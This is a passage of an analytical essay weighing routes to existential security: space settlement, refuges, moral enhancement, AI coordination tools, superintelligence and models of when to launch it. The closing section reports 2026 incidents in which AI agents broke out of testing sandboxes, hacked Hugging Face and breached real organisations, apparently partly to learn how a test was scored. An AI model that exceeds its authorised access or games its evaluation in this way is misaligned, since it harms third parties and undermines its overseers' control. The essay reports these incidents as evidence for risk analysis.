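The political scientist Daniel Deudney, in *Dark Skies* (2020), argues that expansion into space would make humanity less safe. Rockets that carry settlers can also carry bombs, and a society that can steer asteroids can use them as weapons. Settlements would probably become separate states with no government above them. In a passage quoted by Rendall, Deudney compares the future solar system to "the Polynesian diaspora—with hydrogen bombs". He adds that giant lasers might eventually strike across the inner solar system about as quickly as missiles now cross the Earth.

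Rendall answers that long distances make war difficult and usually pointless. Bolivia and Bhutan do not fight each other, because they have few dealings and could hardly reach each other's territory. This argument is persuasive for settlements that want nothing from one another, but less so for a young settlement on Mars that depends on Earth for supplies and wants to govern itself.

The danger could grow faster than the number of settlements, because each new one could go to war with any of the others. Five settlements form ten pairs, and ten form 45. If each pair had a 0.5 per cent chance per century of starting a war that destroyed everyone, adding the original 5 per cent shared danger would bring the total risk to about 10 per cent for five settlements and 24 per cent for ten. The risk for ten would be no better than for Earth alone. The assumption that any war would destroy every settlement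 is a strong one, and Rendall would expect most distant pairs to have almost no chance of fighting. But the example shows how adding settlements could cancel the safety gained from having more of them.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković defends space settlement in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019), a reply to Phil Torres. Torres had predicted that settlers would become different species in endless conflict with one another. Ćirković objects that Torres confuses settling the solar system with settling the galaxy. Messages between planets take minutes or hours, so people on Mars need not become strangers to people on Earth. He also argues that a single biosphere is always more fragile than several.

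His answer is a problem for the argument from independent copies. A hostile AI or a war could spread between settlements that are close enough to keep in touch and govern themselves jointly. If they are far enough apart to be independent, nobody can enforce an agreement between them.

Ćirković also warns that without extensive space technology, natural disasters will end humanity long before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. But natural disasters that large are so rare that people have plenty of time to deal with more urgent dangers first.

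### Comparing refuges with settlements

| Danger | Islands, bunkers and food | Self-sustaining settlements in space |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear winter | Good for some islands, and for most people if trade and new foods work | Good, if nobody attacks them |
| Engineered pandemic | Good, if borders close in time | Very good, unless someone deliberately carries it there |
| Loss of electricity and industry | Good where people farm with simple tools | Good only if the cause stays on Earth, since settlers need machines to breathe |
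| Hostile AI | Poor | Poor, except perhaps for distant and isolated groups |
| Availability | Partly now, and better after a few years of preparation | Unknown |

Nobody has built a settlement that could survive without supplies from Earth, and keeping people alive in a sealed habitat has proved difficult even on Earth. Eight people entered Biosphere 2, a large sealed complex in Arizona, in 1991. Over the next 16 months, the oxygen in their air fell from 21 per cent to about 14 per cent, and the managers had to pump in more. Settlers on Mars would have to solve that problem while making their own tools, medicines and electronics.

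Premise (4) therefore receives only limited support here. Preserving an industrial society through a nuclear winter needs advanced technology, but engineers already know how to make it. Survival would require settlement in space only if a technological catastrophe reached every island and bunker but not Mars. A mirror bacterium might do this if the warnings about it are right, because wind and animals could carry it to even the most remote island. Even then, the life-support equipment that could keep people alive on Mars could also supply a sealed refuge on Earth, which would be cheaper to build and ready sooner.

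## Using technology to improve judgement and cooperation

Refuges and food stores can help people survive a disaster, but the survivors would be no wiser or more cooperative than the people who caused it. Premise (5) is that making people and institutions good enough to do without advanced monitoring and protection would require advanced technology. Its defenders have three main proposals, each meant to address a different shortcoming they see in people.

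| Proposal | What people lack | Why existing means fall short | What technology would supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral enhancement | Enough concern for strangers and for the future | Moral education works slowly and incompletely | Drugs or genetic changes that strengthen altruism and fairness |
| AI tools for cooperation | Good forecasts, and agreements that each side can trust | Skilled forecasters, negotiators and inspectors are scarce | Cheap forecasting, negotiation and monitoring |
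| Superintelligence | Any institution able to stop every dangerous person or project | Weapons are spreading faster than states can control them | A system that ends the danger, or invents something that does |

Each proposal also assumes that the technology would arrive in time and remove more danger than it adds.

### Changing human nature

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu made the best-known case for moral enhancement in *Unfit for the Future* (2012). They start from the fact that harming people is easier than helping them. Almost any driver could kill several pedestrians in a moment, but few people ever get the chance to save that many lives so quickly. Modern weapons make the difference far larger. Human moral psychology evolved when people lived in small groups and had simple tools. People care most about their family and neighbours, give little weight to distant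 harms, and feel hardly any responsibility for damage they do jointly with millions of others. Persson and Savulescu doubt that democracies can overcome these weaknesses, because voters share them. They would keep moral education but want research into biomedical methods that could strengthen its effects.

Persson and Savulescu are concerned with two dangers, attacks by a few people and slow damage by very many, such as climate change. Moral enhancement suits the second better, because a modest rise in average concern for strangers could change the result of an election. Preventing attacks depends on reaching would-be attackers, who are the least likely to volunteer. Suppose 99 per cent of people took a treatment that removed any wish to commit mass murder, but would-be attackers were ten times as likely as others to refuse it. About a tenth of the attackers would remain. In the earlier example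 with a million capable people, the risk would fall from 0.1 to 0.01 catastrophes a year, which leaves only a 37 per cent chance of avoiding one for a century. Persson and Savulescu recognised this difficulty in a 2008 paper and suggested that safe moral enhancement, if developed, should be compulsory.

Nobody has developed a drug that makes people more cooperative. In 2005 Michael Kosfeld and colleagues reported that men who inhaled oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and bonding, entrusted more money to strangers in an investment game. Carolyn Declerck and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020 with several hundred men and found no overall effect. Other experiments, by Carsten De Dreu and colleagues, suggested that oxytocin mainly makes people more loyal to their own group, which would be the wrong change if the danger is war between groups.

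People who are too flawed to cooperate may also be too flawed to enhance themselves well. A government in charge of the programme might promote obedience or patriotism as virtues instead of concern for foreigners. Persson and Savulescu recognised this problem, and they can fairly reply that imperfect people have improved themselves before, for example by founding schools and courts. But this reply supports relying on institutions at least as much as it supports enhancement. If governments could agree on what counts as moral improvement, pursue it honestly and persuade their rivals to do the same, they would already be showing much of the cooperation they are supposed to lack.

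Institutions have also increased cooperation without altering anyone's biology. The criminologist Manuel Eisner estimated that homicide in western Europe fell from 20 to 40 per 100,000 people a year in the late Middle Ages to about one by the mid-twentieth century. Most of the fall came before 1850, so modern medicine and forensic science cannot explain it. Historians usually credit stronger states, better courts and changing manners. France and Germany fought three wars between 1870 and 1945 and none since, though nuclear weapons and American troops in Europe may explain part of that peace.

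These examples refute the idea that human nature severely limits cooperation, but they do not show that institutions can make people good enough to keep societies safe from every danger. Even at one homicide per 100,000 people a year, a world of eight billion would have about 80,000 homicides annually. Societies can survive that when most killers have knives or guns, but not if many of them could release a plague.

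In *Ship of Fools* (2009), the philosopher Mark Walker goes further than Persson and Savulescu. He argues that humans may be unfit to manage this century's technologies, and that civilisation's best bet is to create wiser and more virtuous successors. He presents this as a gamble, but a less dangerous one than carrying on as we are or trying to give up technology. His argument therefore supports the comparative version of the dependence claim more than the new-capability version.

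Genetically altering children to make them wiser would be risky and hard to stop, because parents and scientists would need about twenty years to find out whether an altered child had become a wise adult, and by then there might be thousands more. Improving only intelligence could make matters worse. Persson and Savulescu warned in 2008 that cognitive enhancement without moral enhancement would increase the number of people able to make weapons of mass destruction.

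### Helping people as they are

AI might improve collective decisions without changing anybody's character. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) describes systems that would forecast new dangers, check facts, negotiate for governments and help verify treaties. An AI inspector, for instance, might confirm that a site contained no banned weapons without revealing anything else about the site. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes a future in which anyone could get a superforecaster-quality forecast as easily as they search the internet. Forethought also describes neutral systems that could find complicated bargains in minutes.

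The political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) helps to show what such tools could and could not do. War destroys things that both sides value, so there is usually a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Suppose countries A and B dispute a territory worth 100. Each would lose 10 in a war, whoever won, and A has a 60 per cent chance of winning the whole territory. On average, war is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A and 40 − 10 = 30 to B. Both would therefore do better with any settlement that gives A between 50 and 70 and B the rest.

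Now suppose A's generals believe their chance of winning is 85 per cent. A will demand at least 75, B will concede at most 70, and they may fight. A forecast that both sides trusted could prevent this war. Each side would normally hide its weaknesses and exaggerate its strengths, so the forecaster would need access to both sides' secrets, and both would have to believe that it would not reveal them. That may be difficult if a company in one of the two countries built the forecaster.

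Better forecasts help less when the sides already understand each other. A state that expects to be much weaker in ten years may fight now because it doubts that its rival will keep any agreement later. A leader who needs a war to stay in power may reject a bargain that would be good for the country. AI could make violations of an agreement easier to detect, as in proposals for verifying AI treaties, but other governments would still have to punish them.

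There is some evidence that AI can help ordinary people agree. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues had thousands of people in Britain discuss divisive issues in small groups (*AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation*, 2024). An AI system drafted statements meant to win wide support within each group. Participants preferred these to statements by human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and their views moved closer together. The result is encouraging, but the participants were not negotiating over territory or weapons and lost nothing by agreeing.

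Much simpler equipment has also helped rivals avoid war. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. The next year the two governments set up a direct line with teleprinters, a decades-old technology that they could have installed earlier if they had decided to.

Forethought expects companies to build the most profitable AI tools anyway, but extra effort might bring neglected tools forward by months or perhaps years. This effort could include collecting records of good negotiations to train on, devising tests of a tool's quality, or persuading AI companies to set aside computing power. It would be a form of differential technological development, and one organisation could start this work alone.

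*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a further reason to begin early. If AI improves a society's collective reasoning, its leaders are less likely to mishandle other problems through ignorance or manipulation, and more likely to correct their mistakes.

The same tools could help people cooperate against everyone else. Officers planning a coup, for instance, could use them to find out who would join without alerting anyone who would not. Forethought warns that coordination tools might let small cliques gain power and keep it. Tools for making binding commitments could also make threats more credible, or lock in important choices before people understood them. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* therefore calls speeding up this technology in general "somewhat fraught" and recommends carefully chosen projects.

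AI tools fit the comparative version of the dependence claim, but they depend on general progress in AI. A system that is very good at planning and persuasion may also be dangerous if others use it. A government might therefore want AI to help negotiate a slowdown in the research that makes such help possible.

### Superintelligence as the way out

Some writers think that neither better people nor better tools would be enough. In *Superintelligence and the Future of Governance* (2018), Phil Torres argued that technology is giving individuals and small groups so much destructive power that states are losing the ability to enforce the law. More surveillance by those states would not solve the problem. Torres concluded that the only plausible escape in view was a world government run by a friendly superintelligence, which is the purest form of the new-capability version.

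MIRI (2017), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, reached a similar position by reasoning backwards from a good future:

1. To make wise decisions about the long term, humanity needs a stable period without severe time pressure.
2. That period cannot begin until the acute danger has ended, above all the danger from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work.
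3. Ending the danger will require some new technology that reduces risk.
4. The likeliest way to get this technology soon enough is for a responsible project to build a limited AGI and use it for a few scientific and engineering tasks.
5. The project would need a lead over its rivals, and a thorough understanding of how its own system worked.

MIRI wanted the system to have only the abilities that these tasks required, because it expected every extra ability to make the system harder to align with its developers' intentions. *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* explains that the list described the least surprising route to a good outcome and was not a plan for MIRI to build AGI itself. MIRI expected a risk-mitigating technology to be "necessary", but said in a footnote that less likely paths still deserved some of the world's resources. Together, these statements are closer to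 the comparative version than to the new-capability version.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that AGI is needed because AGI is dangerous. If governments could stop everyone from building AGI, they would not need their own to protect them from other people's. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, called for a worldwide ban on advanced AI and on research into better AI algorithms. Yudkowsky and Soares now think the danger is so great that they would not trust any project to build superintelligence with present methods.

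Yet Yudkowsky and Soares ultimately hope that genetic engineering or some other new technology will produce people intelligent enough to manage the transition to superintelligence safely. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* says such people would probably speed up both AI and research on its safety, but considers it plausible that safety would gain more. An embryo altered today would not become a researcher for more than twenty years. Until then, the ban would have to rely on law, inspection and existing equipment. If it could last that long, the institutional route would be open for at least a generation, possibly longer.

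Arturo Macías, writing in 2023, based his case on nuclear war instead. He thought the world had been lucky to avoid one since 1945 and that human institutions make too many mistakes to keep avoiding it. He argued that a superhuman AI could predict the results of policies better than any government, and he expected it to be impartial because it would not belong to any human group. He challenged anyone who wanted to ban the technology to propose another way to escape the nuclear danger.

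However, Macías himself described a slower, social way to reduce the risk of war. As wealth comes to depend more on skills and less on land, conquest becomes less profitable. Trade and contact between national elites also give countries more to lose from war. He believed this process worked fairly well for about 25 years after the Cold War, until Russia and China became more autocratic, and he did not rule out that it might still succeed. The reversal is good evidence that social progress is unreliable, but much weaker evidence that AI would do better. The company or government that built the AI would have its own interests, and the AI might acquire aims nobody intended.

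In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), AI researcher Andrew Critch criticized plans for one group to use AGI for a single decisive act, such as disabling all its rivals' AI chips. He argued that a company with such a plan would frighten other companies and governments, giving them reason to race against it or sabotage it. He thought the world could take drastic action through legitimate means. For example, developers could show governments what their systems can do, and governments could then regulate everyone.

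Similar problems arise if a country is in charge. Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed in 2024 that the United States should race ahead of China and spend part of its lead on safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) objects that China might start a preventive war before the United States succeeded, and that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home. Such a plan needs a sufficient lead, a safe system and trustworthy owners. If it had a 70 per cent chance of meeting each condition, given that it had met the previous ones, its overall chance of success would be only about a third.

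Torres and Macías may be right that superintelligence could lower risk further than anything else, but nobody has shown that all the slower methods must fail. Settling the dispute then depends on how dangerous superintelligence would be and how much safer people could make it by waiting.

### How long to wait

Damon Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) weighs the transition risk of launching a superintelligence against the state risk of living without one. Let p be the chance that a launch today would cause an existential catastrophe, and h the yearly state risk. The model assumes that a successful launch ends all further danger. Waiting another year then improves humanity's chances if, during that year, p falls by more than

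h × (1 − p).

If the yearly state risk is 0.1 per cent and the launch risk is 20 per cent, launching now gives humanity an 80 per cent chance of survival. Waiting a year for safety research improves that chance only if the research cuts the launch risk by more than about 0.08 percentage points (0.001 × 0.8 = 0.0008). Waiting would raise the chance to 80.02 per cent if the research cut the launch risk to 19.9 per cent, but would lower it to 79.97 per cent if the research cut the risk only to 19.95 per cent.

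The best time to launch is when the yearly improvement has shrunk to the threshold. The table shows the result for a launch risk that starts at 20 per cent and falls by the same proportion every year.

| Yearly state risk | Yearly fall in launch risk | Best delay | Humanity's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | One tenth | 51 years | 99% |
| 0.1% | One tenth | 29 years | 96% |
| 0.1% | One hundredth | 79 years | 84% |
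| 1% | One tenth | 8 years | 84% |
| 1% | One hundredth | None | 80% |

Institutions can therefore be valuable even to someone who thinks superintelligence is the only permanent escape. If treaties reduced the yearly state risk from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent, people could reasonably spend 51 years making the launch safer instead of 29. If institutions kept lowering the state risk towards zero, the launch might never be worth its danger.

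Binder also noticed that a government may accept more risk than is good for humanity. In this example, a government that sees a 1 per cent yearly chance of its own destruction would launch after eight years, when the launch risk was still almost 9 per cent. Humanity as a whole, facing a yearly state risk of 0.1 per cent, would do better to wait until the launch risk was below 1 per cent. Sharing a new safety technique could even backfire if it made the system just safe enough for such a government to launch.

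All three inputs are guesses. The state risk of 0.1 per cent a year is the Stern Review's assumption. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* puts the state risk from nature, nuclear war and environmental damage at only about 0.003 per cent a year. But its estimates for other future technologies, such as engineered diseases, add up to about 8 per cent over the century, or another 0.08 per cent a year if spread evenly. The Stern Review's figure is therefore reasonable if delaying AI would not also delay those technologies.

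The 20 per cent is a round number. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) assumes a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome, partly on the basis of surveys of more than 2,700 researchers. Between 38 and 51 per cent of them saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster on that scale. Yudkowsky and Soares think disaster is almost certain. Surveys can show how worried researchers are, but the researchers' estimates are not based on observing a superintelligence.

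The rate of improvement is the hardest to estimate. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* guesses that a year of research lowers the risk by about one percentage point, starting from 50 per cent. That rate is far above the threshold, so delay is worthwhile, though probably not for centuries, because progress will slow once the easiest safety problems are solved. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) recommends preparing for a long halt because nobody knows how hard the problem is. It also doubts that AI could shorten the wait by doing the safety research, since a system capable enough to help much might already be dangerous.

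Gan's model of an AI company shows how much a plan can depend on this unknown. The danger from the company's final system would be about 57 times a proposed safety limit. If the company used all its computing power for safety research, it could halve the danger every 2.9 months and would need at least 17 months to meet the limit. If the research were half as productive, the company would need at least 34 months, but Gan allows only 30 months for all of development because a rival might catch up by then.

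Competition can also reverse the result of the simpler calculation. Suppose a year's delay would lower a careful company's launch risk from 20 to 18 per cent, but would create a 20 per cent chance that a reckless competitor launched first, with a risk of 40 per cent. The average risk after delay would be 0.8 × 18 + 0.2 × 40 = 22.4 per cent, which is higher than 20 per cent, so the careful company should launch immediately. If the two companies could agree to wait, delay would again reduce the risk. This is a strong reason to work on cooperation before superintelligence is possible, rather than leave it to superintelligence.

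### Bostrom's case for a short delay

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches a much less patient conclusion because he considers only the interests of people already alive. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and he hopes that a superintelligence could cure most of what kills them. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would raise this to 1,400 by keeping everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. On these assumptions, if the only choice were between launching now and never launching, launching would increase life expectancy even if the risk of it killing everyone were as high as 97 per cent.

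When delay is possible, the threshold for waiting is still much higher than Binder's. A person with 40 years left faces a yearly risk of death of about 2.5 per cent, 25 times the state risk of 0.1 per cent. With an initial launch risk of 20 per cent, Bostrom's formula favours waiting only if a year of research lowers that risk by more than about 1.9 percentage points. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recommends a delay of eight months, compared with 29 years in the calculation for humanity's survival. If the risk falls by half each year, it recommends 2.6 years, and if the risk falls by only a hundredth, it recommends no delay.

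Bostrom does not claim to have settled what governments should do, and he sets aside the interests of future generations, the main reason many people worry about extinction. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström nevertheless reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. He and Bostrom disagree largely about whose lives should count.

How people value longer and richer lives also matters. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers a planner who values extra consumption much less as people get richer, much as in the models where wealth makes societies more cautious. Even if AI raised economic growth to 30 per cent a year, this planner would accept at most about a 0.0028 per cent chance of extinction. Under other assumptions about the value of consumption, the planner would accept a far higher chance. Neither this figure nor Bostrom's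 97 per cent is an estimate of how dangerous superintelligence would be.

Bostrom suggests moving quickly towards AGI and then pausing briefly before putting it into general use. Researchers could learn much more from the real system than from its weaker predecessors, so a month's delay at that stage might improve safety more than a month's delay now. He warns that a badly designed pause could do harm. A pause that came too early might make people unwilling to accept a later one, and an exemption for national security could move the work into secret military projects. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI capabilities might jump dangerously when it ended.

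A late pause would be safe only if researchers could study a very capable system without losing control of it. Reports from 2026 give reason to doubt that they could. In its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI described how its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of a newer model that did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do.

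We cannot tell from these incidents whether the risk from superintelligence is 2, 20 or 90 per cent. The damage was limited, and METR thought the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. But the failures count against a very low estimate of the transition risk, because they involved systems much weaker than a superintelligence and happened during testing, when Bostrom expects the most valuable safety work to be done. They also affect the case for AI tools, because an agent that negotiates or inspects on a government's behalf must stay within its instructions. However, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the attack and strengthened its controls, so delay can at least give developers time to repair known weaknesses.
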